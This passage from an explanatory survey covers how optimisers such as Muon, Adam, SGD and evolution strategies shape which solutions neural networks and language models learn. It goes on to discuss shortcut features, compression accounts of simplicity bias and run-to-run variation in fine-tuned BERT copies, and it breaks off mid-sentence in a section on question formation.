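The theory of saddles and stages assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers train large language models with Adam, and some have moved to Muon, a newer optimiser that often trains faster. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) list DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, and argue that Muon trades simplicity bias for speed.

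### Two ways to rescale a step

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and sets the weight's step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. If one weight has a steady gradient of 10 and another has a steady gradient of 0.01, gradient descent moves the first weight 1,000 times as far, but Adam moves both by about the same amount. Theorists often study sign descent instead, which drops the averaging and moves every weight downhill by a fixed amount.

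Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at a time. It keeps a running average of the matrix's recent gradients, which is itself a matrix and can be split into components, each with a singular value that measures its size. Muon sets all these singular values to approximately one, so each step goes about equally far along every component. Most of the theory concerns a simplified version, spectral gradient descent, which uses only the latest gradient and sets the singular values to exactly one.

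For example, a gradient with the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) has singular values of 4 and 1. Simplified Muon replaces it with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular values are both 1. Sign descent replaces every entry with 1, which gives singular values of 2 and 0, so the weak component gets no step. But if we describe the same data in coordinates that line up with the components, the gradient has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and sign descent takes the same balanced step as Muon. Adam's effect on the order of learning can therefore depend on how the data are encoded.

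### The weak component finishes first

In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns a component of strength s in a time proportional to 1/s. Under simplified Muon, the component's two weights, a and b, grow at a constant rate, however small the gradient is. If that rate is 1 and they start near zero, a = b = t, so their product is t² and reaches s at time √s. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) derives this result.

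| Method | Relative time for strength 4 | Relative time for strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 4 |
| Simplified Muon | 2 | 1 |

The times are comparable only within a row. At time 1, simplified Muon has brought both components to a size of 1, so the weak one is complete and the strong one is a quarter complete. Both start growing together, and the weak one finishes first only because its target size is smaller. Adding layers narrows the gap between their finishing times. With four layers, the time is proportional to the fourth root of s, so the ratio of the strong component's time to the weak one's falls from 2 to about 1.4.

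Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, found the same order of completion and no plateaus. Muon's steps don't shrink near a saddle. This makes it fast, but it also means that simplified Muon lacks the low-rank stages at which gradient descent can stop.

If only one matrix fits the data, Muon and gradient descent should both reach it, though by different routes. When many fit, the two methods can also end on different matrices. Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) tested this in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* by recovering matrices from limited measurements. Muon tended to make the singular values more equal, whereas gradient descent from small weights favours a few large ones.

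Gradient descent and Muon differ similarly in how they learn attention heads. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that, for a simplified form of attention with idealised starting weights, gradient descent learns one head at a time, while simplified Muon learns them all together. In a simulation with 20 heads, gradient descent activated only as many as the task needed, while Muon activated all of them.

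Learning everything at once can be an advantage. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied a small attention model that recalls facts such as the capital of France. The model needs information about both the subject (France) and the relation (capital). With 64 subjects and 16 relations, gradient descent took about twice as long to learn the subject information as the relation information, but simplified Muon learned both in nearly the same time. Under sign descent, the result depended on how the words were turned into vectors. Some encodings removed the delay, some kept it long, and one led the model to learn the subject information first.

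### Digits with an extra pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the full version of Muon on a small image classifier. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so the network could get the right answer from either the shape or the pixel. They then tested the network on digits with no added pixel and on digits with the pixel in a different digit's position.

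When the shape and the pixel disagreed, the network trained with SGD still followed the shape more often at the end of training, and training ten times longer didn't seem to change this. The network trained with Muon began to use the pixel earlier and ended up following it more often.

In the linear theory, gradient descent favours strong components, and a shape made of many pixels can be a stronger signal than one pixel, even though the single pixel is a simpler clue by most definitions. SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on plain digits when the pixel was dim, but Muon did when the researchers made it bright. The pattern was similar when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel, though for those runs the researchers measured accuracy on images where the two clues disagreed.

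Their explanation is that SGD concentrates on whichever clue is stronger, which helps if that clue is the shape and hurts if it is the pixel. The evidence for this is partly indirect. They assumed clue strengths that followed the linear theory, rather than measuring them inside the network, and showed that these gave curves like the observed ones. They also found that both clues could be read from the last hidden layer of both networks, so the optimisers differed in how much weight the output gave each clue. They compared peak accuracy, which assumes that someone can stop training at the best moment. Finding that moment would require test images without the misleading pixel.

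### Where Adam's richer solutions help

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) had viewed optimisers without a strong simplicity bias more favourably. They studied a two-layer ReLU network that separates two classes of points. One class forms a cluster on the left, and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster.

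Gradient descent learned the straight line, while Adam learned a bent one. For each neuron, the horizontal part of the gradient tends to be larger than the vertical part, so gradient descent turns the neurons until they respond only to horizontal position. Sign descent moves equally far in both directions, so some neurons end up pointing diagonally, towards the upper and lower clusters. The researchers proved this for sign descent with unlimited data and a simplified loss, and saw the same contrast when they trained with Adam on a finite sample. Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher in this example.

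The differences were larger on data with a misleading clue. In one experiment, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green one. With the colours swapped at test time, the network trained with SGD classified 66.6% of images correctly, and the one trained with Adam classified 86% correctly. The SGD network also agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which suggests that the SGD network's decision rule was closer to linear.

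A harder test, called Dominoes, puts a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matches the label, and the digit matches it 95% of the time. On the worst-performing group of test images, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks still relied heavily on the digit. But the network trained with Adam had learned more about the photographs. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. Adam also did better on the worst group in four standard benchmarks of photographs and text, including one where birds usually appear against a typical background.

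These results seem to conflict with the pixel experiment, in which Adam also did worse than SGD when the pixel had its standard brightness. But the ranking changed with brightness, which suggests how both can be right. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues analysed a set of digits in which colour matched the label 99% of the time, and found that the strongest components of the images corresponded to colour and the weaker ones to shape. A preference for strong components therefore favours colour, the misleading clue, in such data. Muon did much better than two comparison methods on the digits with unusual colours, especially early in training. When the pixel is dim, the useful clue is probably the stronger one, so the same preference helps.

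This account fits the results, but the brightness test covers only one small network and one artificial clue. A stronger test would first measure how strong the useful and misleading clues are in ordinary datasets, then predict which optimiser will do better on each. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues note that simplicity bias can help when the test data resemble the training data, and they do not argue that richer features are always better.

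### Finding a shared rule

Dragutinović and colleagues also looked for tasks where simplicity bias should help a network find a rule that applies in several settings. In their routing task, a linear network has seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each domain has its own input or output layer, and all domains share a hidden layer of 64 × 64 weights. The network always has to turn the numbers 1 to 4 into the same four output vectors, but each input domain encodes the numbers differently.

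Training covered only 14 of the 49 possible pairings of input and output domains. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted these 14 almost perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct answers for the 35 unseen pairings, and its hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task requires. The network trained with simplified Muon did poorly on the unseen pairings, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank (a measure of how many singular values are substantial).

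Earlier theory of such networks explains why SGD finds the shared solution. A representation used for all 14 training pairings gets a gradient from each of them, so it grows faster than one used for a single pairing. Growth is exponential at first, so this advantage soon becomes overwhelming. Setting the singular values to one removes the advantage, and which solution the network learns then depends on other factors, such as the random starting weights.

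They saw a similar difference in a two-layer transformer that predicted the next number in sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. With a skip of 3, for example, the sequence runs 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. They trained it on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3 and tested it on −2. With SGD, the transformer did nearly as well on the unseen skip as on the skip of 2, but with Muon it did badly. Adam didn't find the shared rule either.

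However, SGD also failed on the unseen skip when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation, or put ordinary neural layers between the attention layers. Most language models have all three. The experiment shows that the choice of optimiser can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect SGD to find such rules in a full-sized model.

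### Small batches restore some of the order

Most theory of simplified Muon assumes that each step uses the whole training set. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) found that noise from small batches can bring back the tendency to learn strong components first.

Suppose the true gradients along two components are 0.2 and 0.1, and each batch adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Along each component, simplified Muon takes a step of fixed size whose direction depends only on the sign of the noisy gradient. That direction is right about 58% of the time for the stronger component and 54% for the weaker one. Averaged over many batches, the components move about 0.16 and 0.08 of a full step, so the stronger one again moves twice as fast. This ratio holds only when the noise is large compared with the gradients.

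In their simplified equations for a two-layer network, the stronger components came earlier but without the long delays of gradient descent. The separation between components was clearer in deeper networks. They also showed that noise can change the final solution. On a task whose true answer had only five nonzero coefficients, full-batch sign descent reached a low training loss with many nonzero coefficients, while small batches or added noise recovered the sparse answer.

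Small batches don't always restore the bias. The routing experiment used batches of only 14 examples, one for each training pairing, and simplified Muon still did not learn the shared rule.

Jacobs and Burkholz then trained larger models with Muon. In an image transformer, smaller batches led to lower effective rank, as their theory predicts. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they increased the learning rate in proportion. Effective rank describes the weights rather than the function they compute, so even a large change would be only indirect evidence of a simpler solution.

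### Language models

Tests on language models mostly compare Muon with Adam or AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained small transformers on simple stories and found that Muon learned both rare and frequent words faster than SGD or Adam. The theory predicts faster learning of rare words if they correspond to weak components. Beneventano and colleagues report that Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW in a small language model, but that AdamW did better in a small image transformer.

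Muon's lead may not last when developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset). Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with each optimiser. Muon reached a lower loss on general text (2.974 against 3.010), but it could lose its advantage after fine-tuning on mathematics. Based on a separate experiment with artificial text, they suggest that Muon tends to memorise examples rather than learn patterns, which matters more when there is little data. This possible explanation is the closest link so far between the toy experiments and language models, but the fine-tuning result could have other causes.

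The largest comparison is *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), which covers nearly 600 initial training runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models with 30 million to 600 million weights. Muon consistently had lower loss before fine-tuning. But once the initial training set was large enough, AdamW gave a better balance between learning the new task and retaining earlier knowledge. For one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens of initial training text per weight in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest.

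Li, Gai and colleagues explain the reversal by how well a model's predictions withstand small disturbances. They did not measure whether either optimiser found simpler functions. Comparisons with AdamW are also a poor test of simplicity bias, because Adam behaves differently from gradient descent in the simplified models. A comparison with plain SGD would be more informative, but Dragutinović and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know how to train large language models with SGD, because training becomes unstable.

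## Does a network trained by evolution end up with a different solution?

SGD, Adam and Muon all need a gradient, though they process it in different ways. Evolution strategies need only a score for each candidate network. Researchers now use evolution strategies to train language models with billions of weights, so the results can be compared with gradient-based training of the same model.

### Climbing a blurred objective

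Let θ stand for all the weights of a network. At each step, the program makes N copies and adds random noise to each one. Copy n has the weights θ + σε_n, where the entries of ε_n come from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of noise. The program scores every copy on the task, then shifts and rescales the scores so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. If r_n is the rescaled score of copy n, the update is

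θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ r_n ε_n

where α sets the step size. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this form, which leaves out the usual division by σ because changing α has the same effect.

For example, suppose a network with one weight has two copies, with ε = 0.8 and ε = −1.2, and the first copy scores higher. The rescaled scores are 1 and −1, so the average is (0.8 + 1.2)/2 = 1 and the weight rises by α. The worse copy also contributes to this rise, because its negative score moves the weight in the direction opposite to its ε.

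The copies form a cloud around θ, and the method moves θ to raise the cloud's average score. This average is a blurred version of the objective, which replaces the score at each point with a weighted average of the scores around it. If copies on one side of θ score higher, moving the cloud to that side raises the average. With unlimited copies, the update would point exactly where the blurred objective rises fastest. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) notes that this works even when the original objective has jumps. For example, a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the number of correct answers the same, so the gradient of that number is zero almost everywhere, but its average over many noisy copies changes smoothly.

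Blurring can change which solution is best. Suppose an objective with one weight has two well-separated Gaussian (bell-curve) peaks. Blurring with a Gaussian of width σ lowers a peak of height h and width w to a height of h × w/√(w² + σ²).

| Peak | Width | Original height | Height with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.1 | 1 | about 0.20 |
| Broad | 1 | 0.8 | about 0.72 |

The narrow peak is higher in the original objective, but the broad one is higher once σ exceeds about 0.08. The loss of height multiplies across weights, so a peak this narrow in ten directions would keep less than a ten-millionth of its height at σ = 0.5. Survival of the flattest is a similar effect in evolving populations.

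In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) tested this preference on control tasks such as balancing a pole. They added noise to copies of trained networks and measured how much noise made half of the copies fail. Networks trained with evolution strategies tolerated more noise than those trained with PPO, a standard gradient-based method, in every setting where they compared the two. Networks from a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best individuals instead of averaging over all of them, were generally in between. The preference is a disadvantage when good solutions need finely tuned weights. On a simulated running task, gradient-based methods reached higher scores, probably because they could climb narrow peaks that evolution strategies smooth out.

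### Robust solutions need not be simple

Robustness depends on the weights around a solution, while simplicity is a property of the function the network computes. A network can make a complicated function more robust by computing it three times and taking a majority vote. If noise independently breaks each copy 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. This makes the network larger without making the function simpler. Similarly, bloat protects evolved programs from crossover by making them longer.

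Blurring may still favour simple functions, because it penalises solutions that need precise weights, and Rahaman and colleagues found that rapidly varying functions tend to need them. But a network with billions of weights can store a very complicated function even if each weight is only roughly right.

### Similar accuracy, distant weights

In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, with evolution strategies and, separately, with GRPO. GRPO is a gradient-based method that has the model write several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The four tasks were Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), mathematics, chemistry questions and yes-or-no questions about a text, each with 200 training examples. Evolution strategies used 30 noisy copies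 of the model per step. The table shows accuracy in percent after training on each task separately.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies, 100 steps | Evolution strategies, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

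Evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracies, but the researchers estimate that 100 steps of evolution strategies took about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO, and 300 steps about 11 times as much.

The two methods produced very different weights. After training on Countdown, evolution strategies had moved the weights 87.3 from their starting point, and GRPO had moved them 1.0. After all four tasks in sequence, the distances were 173 and 1.84. The two updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001 between them. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2–4% for evolution strategies.

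Even so, Hoy and colleagues found that accuracy never dropped sharply when they mixed the two sets of weights in different proportions, so the two solutions were not on separate peaks.

They explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the score, so the noise along them is unrelated to r_n, but the update adds it anyway. Gradient descent doesn't move along a direction whose gradient is zero. If every direction were irrelevant, the squared distance after T steps would be about

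α²Td/N

where d is the number of weights. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4.02 billion and N = 30, this gives a distance of 86.8, almost exactly what they measured. Nearly all the movement therefore looks like drift that has nothing to do with the task.

The random walk does not show that the useful parts of the two updates were the same. If evolution strategies had made the same update as GRPO plus random drift, the cosine between the two updates would have been about 1/87, or 0.011, which is roughly 100 times the measured value. Either the methods improved the model in different ways, or most of GRPO's update was also irrelevant to the task.

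*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Evolution strategies moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. When the researchers reset the smallest changes to zero, accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until they had reset a large majority of the changes.

### Do the models behave differently?

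Distant weights could still compute nearly the same function, so a better test is to compare what the models do. Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of computation and measured how often a single answer was right, and how often at least one of 32 answers was. For the Llama model with 3 billion weights, the averages over six sets of questions were:

| Training | One answer | At least one of 32 |
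|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO makes the model's most common answers even more likely, which helps accuracy on a single attempt but can displace rarer correct answers. Evolution strategies preserved more of these rarer answers in all four models. In the largest model, however, single-attempt accuracy fell slightly, from 60.1% before training to 59.6% after evolution strategies.

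Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, saw the same pattern on mathematics in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On school-level problems, models trained with evolution strategies typically caught up with those trained by reinforcement learning (training from scores, as GRPO does) when allowed two answers per problem, and did better when allowed more.

The methods can also differ in what a model forgets. When Hoy and colleagues trained on the four tasks in sequence, accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, scores rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 with GRPO. In a single repeat with a Llama model, evolution strategies reached 37.4% accuracy on Countdown just after training on it, but this fell to 20.3% after training on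 the other three tasks. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

According to Hoy and colleagues, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) attributes such losses to the large, dense changes in the weights. Ba and colleagues disagree, because their models generally kept their other abilities even though evolution strategies also moved them much further than GRPO did. They suspect the earlier result came from overfitting a small training set. The random-walk formula suggests both could be right, since drift may be harmless up to some distance and harmful beyond it. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, 300 steps per task caused much more forgetting than 100.

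These experiments show that the two methods can produce different functions, but not whether either function is simpler. The researchers measured accuracy, variety and forgetting, which don't establish how simple a function is. For example, a model that gives a wider range of answers could be following simpler or more complicated rules.

### Steering billions of weights with 30 copies

It is surprising that evolution strategies work at this scale. Earlier researchers often used 10,000 copies or more per step on much smaller networks and explained the method as a way of estimating the gradient. Thirty copies can't give an accurate estimate of a gradient with billions of entries.

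Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *HYPER-ES* that a search over all the weights is ineffective and unstable, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the most useful one. The typical cosine between the two is about 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights this is 0.000012, and the best of 30 random directions would usually have a cosine only two or three times as large. Their method first takes a few gradient steps on different parts of the training data, then evolves a way to combine the resulting updates. For the smallest model, this reduces the search to 960 numbers.

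Another possible explanation is selection. If a trained language model has many better versions nearby, 30 copies might include some of them, and the method could move towards those. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found evidence against this in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, and compared each noisy copy with its parent, the model it came from. Partway through training, the share of copies that beat the parent fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving.

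For example, suppose the parent scores 70, and noise of the usual size damages any copy enough to lower its score by 10 points. A copy whose noise happens to point in a useful direction gains back 2 points, and a copy with the opposite noise loses 2 more. The copies score 62 and 58, both worse than the parent, but their rescaled scores are 1 and −1, so the update still moves towards the better copy.

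The update does much less damage than the noise because averaging cancels most of the useless movement. With 30 copies and α equal to half of σ, as in these experiments, the update is about 11 times shorter than the noise in one copy. If damage grows with the square of the distance, it falls from 10 points to about 0.08. The useful movement doesn't cancel, and on average it keeps up to half its size, which adds about 1 point.

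Dailey and colleagues also tested selection directly, by moving only towards the best of the 30 copies and shortening the step to the usual length. The model improved, but less than with the full average. Reducing the noise produced more copies that beat the parent but slowed training. Even slight changes to the weights make the scores jump around, and with little noise these jumps obscure the difference between good and bad directions.

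Their results don't support the idea of an accurate gradient estimate either. They calculate that each update moves the 7-billion-weight model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The disagreement is partly about words, because the updates follow the slope of the blurred objective on average, although any single update is a very poor estimate of it. Gu and colleagues are right that random directions are nearly useless one at a time, but the search can still work if the model tolerates most of the irrelevant movement.

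The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that evolution strategies settle on broad peaks. At the start of training, adding noise to the model's weights barely changed its average score. After 500 steps on Sudoku, noise of the size used in training lowered the average score far below that of the model without noise. Training therefore made the model less robust to noise, though it may still be more robust than one trained by gradients.

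### Population size and speed

Dailey and colleagues found that larger populations gave more improvement per step on Sudoku, but only up to around 30 copies. Beyond that, adding copies still shortened the update by removing more of the useless movement, but the useless movement that remained was doing little harm.

Ba and colleagues report that larger models need fewer copies. After 300 updates on school mathematics, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the training score by 0.035 in a model with half a billion weights and by 0.003 in one with 3 billion. But the larger model was already scoring about 0.9, which left less room for a difference.

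The evidence on speed is mixed. Qiu and colleagues compared evolution strategies with two gradient-based methods, PPO and GRPO, on Countdown, using seven models and the same number of scored answers for each method. Evolution strategies scored higher on all seven. On one model with 3 billion weights, they scored 60.5%, against 32.5% for the best gradient-based result. In most cases, they matched the gradient-based methods with less than 20% as many scored answers.

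Hoy and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In 100 steps on Countdown, evolution strategies evaluated 600,000 answers, about 15 times as many as GRPO, and reached similar accuracy. Different models and settings may explain much of this conflict. Counting only answers also makes GRPO look more efficient than it is, because it needs computation to find gradients too. When Ba and colleagues gave both methods the same total computation, GRPO improved single-answer accuracy more.

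### Evolving the starting weights

An animal inherits an evolved brain, which then learns. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, imitated this with small networks that learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. In each generation, they trained every network for 100 passes through the data and selected the ones that did best afterwards. The offspring inherited their parents' weights from before training, with small random changes, so evolution could favour networks that learned well but could not pass on what they had learned.

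A network with ordinary random starting weights needed 1,597 passes to learn the task, while networks produced by 4,000 generations of evolution needed 148, although they were no better at the task before training. Ordinary networks learned to separate plants from animals first, then birds from fish, as the theory of strong components predicts, but the evolved networks showed no such clear order. A plain genetic algorithm with no gradient training kept the usual order, so replacing gradients with evolution isn't enough to remove it.

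The speed-up excludes the computation needed to evolve the starting weights, which would take 40 million passes with 100 networks in each generation. Evolution and the final training also used the same task, so the experiment can't show whether the evolved weights help with new tasks.

A simpler explanation may be that the starting weights grew larger over the generations, which can by itself speed up learning and remove its stages. The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 4,000 generations would, without selection, spread them to a standard deviation of about 0.6. Comparing the evolved networks with random networks of the same weight size would test this explanation.

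### Two networks that draw the same picture

Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argued in 2025 that evolution and SGD can produce networks with the same output but different internal organisation. They studied small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and the program mutated the networks that drew them. This open-ended search had no fixed target. The researchers then used SGD to train networks to reproduce some of the finished pictures.

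In the evolved network for a picture of a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, while changing a weight in the SGD version tended to distort the picture in less meaningful ways. The SGD version has been called fractured, because it builds one regularity, such as left–right symmetry, from several unrelated pieces, and entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another. The evolved version has been called unified and factored.

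The comparison covers only a few tiny networks, which differed in more than whether evolution or SGD produced them. People guided the Picbreeder search, and its networks started small and gained neurons as the pictures became more complex. SGD trained a network of fixed size to reproduce a finished picture. Any of these differences could explain why the Picbreeder networks were more cleanly organised. The researchers' suggestion that large models have fractured representations is still a hypothesis.

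If the claim is right, it also shows a limit of the usual measures of simplicity. The two networks compute almost the same function, so P(f) and Lempel-Ziv complexity would hardly distinguish them, even if they work very differently inside.

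## When two rules fit the same data, which does a network learn, and how often?

The two skull-drawing networks produced nearly the same picture. But two rules can agree on all the training data and disagree on new inputs, so it matters which one a network has learned. One may rely on a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in other settings. For example, water in the background is a shortcut for recognising waterbirds.

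### Lines and slabs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built data in which they knew every available rule. Each example had 50 features, any one of which was enough to identify its class. One feature was linear, with positive values for one class and negative for the other. The other 49 were "slabs", in which the classes alternate in five bands along a line. The researchers measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs in order to separate the classes using that feature, which is one for the linear feature and four for a slab.

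Shuffling a feature's values between test examples shows whether a trained network uses that feature. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slabs changed none of its answers and had almost no effect on its confidence, and the result was the same with 249 slabs. The networks were able to learn slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained on the same number of examples without the linear feature.

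Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-band slab feature. The network relies almost entirely on the linear feature, even if the two classes are much closer together along it than along the slab. Training therefore doesn't always find the boundary that leaves the most room around the examples.

The theory of early learning suggests that this happens because a network with small weights responds first to features that correlate with the label. If the bands of a slab are symmetrical, both classes have the same average position, so the slab feature doesn't correlate with the label. The linear feature therefore has both a stronger early signal and a simpler boundary, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The feature with the simpler boundary doesn't always have the stronger early signal,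 as in the digit-and-pixel experiment, where SGD favoured the shape over a single pixel.

The preference persisted when the linear feature was less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature carried no information for 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time, while a rule based on the seven-band slabs was always right. The networks did not use the slabs and scored 94–95% on test data. They scored 98–99.9% on the training data, so they had probably memorised many of the examples that the linear feature could not classify.

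All these datasets are artificial. Researchers use such data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition, according to Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. Results on photographs are more mixed. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted the strength of the bias in CLIP, a family of image models from OpenAI. A stronger bias went with better accuracy on images from new settings but worse resistance to deliberate distortions. Shah and colleagues had suggested that the bias could harm both.

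### The cost of a rule in bits

The amount of training data may also affect which rule a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a form of compression. Suppose we want to send someone the labels for a set of images that they already have. We can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever information they need to correct its errors. The total cost is

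length of the rule + number of examples × average correction cost

The account predicts that a network will learn the rule with the lowest total.

Suppose a 10-bit rule errs on 10% of cases and a 200-bit rule makes no errors. An efficient code uses 0.15 bits to confirm each correct prediction of the short rule and 3.32 bits to correct each wrong one, an average of 0.469 bits per example.

| Training examples | Total for the 10-bit rule | Total for the 200-bit rule |
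|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 bits | 200 bits |
| 405 | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 479 bits | 200 bits |

The long rule takes 190 more bits to describe, so it gives the shorter total description only after about 190/0.469, or 405, examples. If the short rule erred on only 5% of cases, the switch would happen after about 660 examples. If it made no errors, the switch would never happen, which fits Shah and colleagues' result for the perfect linear feature.

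Their less accurate linear feature is also compatible with this account. It determines the label for nine examples in ten and leaves it completely uncertain for the rest, which each need one bit to specify the label. That averages only 0.1 bits per example, so with the rule lengths above, the switch would come after 1,900 examples. Training on increasingly large sets would show whether the networks eventually start using the slabs.

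Marty and colleagues tested their account by training networks to decide whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit always gave the right label and the colour gave it 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on more.

In another version, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Each image also had one of 100 watermarks, which showed how to interpret the colour. A network that memorised what every watermark meant could predict every label. With a moderate amount of data, networks relied mainly on the digit, but with more data they switched to the watermarks. More data can therefore lead a network to learn a rule that fails when the watermarks change.

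The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across different levels of accuracy and numbers of watermarks. But the networks switched gradually, while the account predicts a sudden change.

The close match is less surprising given how the researchers estimated a rule's length. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra prediction error the networks made before learning that feature. A rule therefore counts as short if this kind of network can learn it from few examples. The experiment shows that how easily a network learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when both are present, but it doesn't show that the preferred rule is short by any independent measure.

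### One hundred copies of BERT

The compression account predicts a single rule for each dataset, but repeated training runs can learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

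On new examples from the same source, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on syntax, using examples where a common shortcut fails. The shortcut is to assume the first sentence implies the second whenever the second contains only words from the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Random guessing would score 50% on this test.

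| Why the shortcut fails | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Misleading prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Misleading relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Misleading "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence read as active | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On average, the copies tended to use the shortcut, but how strongly varied from run to run. Passive sentences were the only kind that nearly all the copies got wrong.

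The copies may have learned two distinct rules rather than many mixtures of the two. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' finding that copies using syntax and copies using word overlap lay in two separate basins of the loss. Small random differences in fine-tuning were apparently enough to determine which basin a run ended up in.

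Repeating the pretraining adds more variation. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), pairs of fine-tuned models from the same pretraining run gave the same answer to 88.3% of the questions that contradict such shortcuts, while pairs from different runs agreed on 81.9%.

### Runs that split into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied a clearer choice between two rules by training small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "The cat will sleep" into "Will the cat sleep?" One rule moves the first auxiliary verb. The other, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules differ on "The cat that can swim will sleep", where the first auxiliary is "can". All the questions in the training data fitted both rules. On the test, a network that follows the main-clause rule scores 100%, and one that follows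 the first-auxiliary rule scores 0%.

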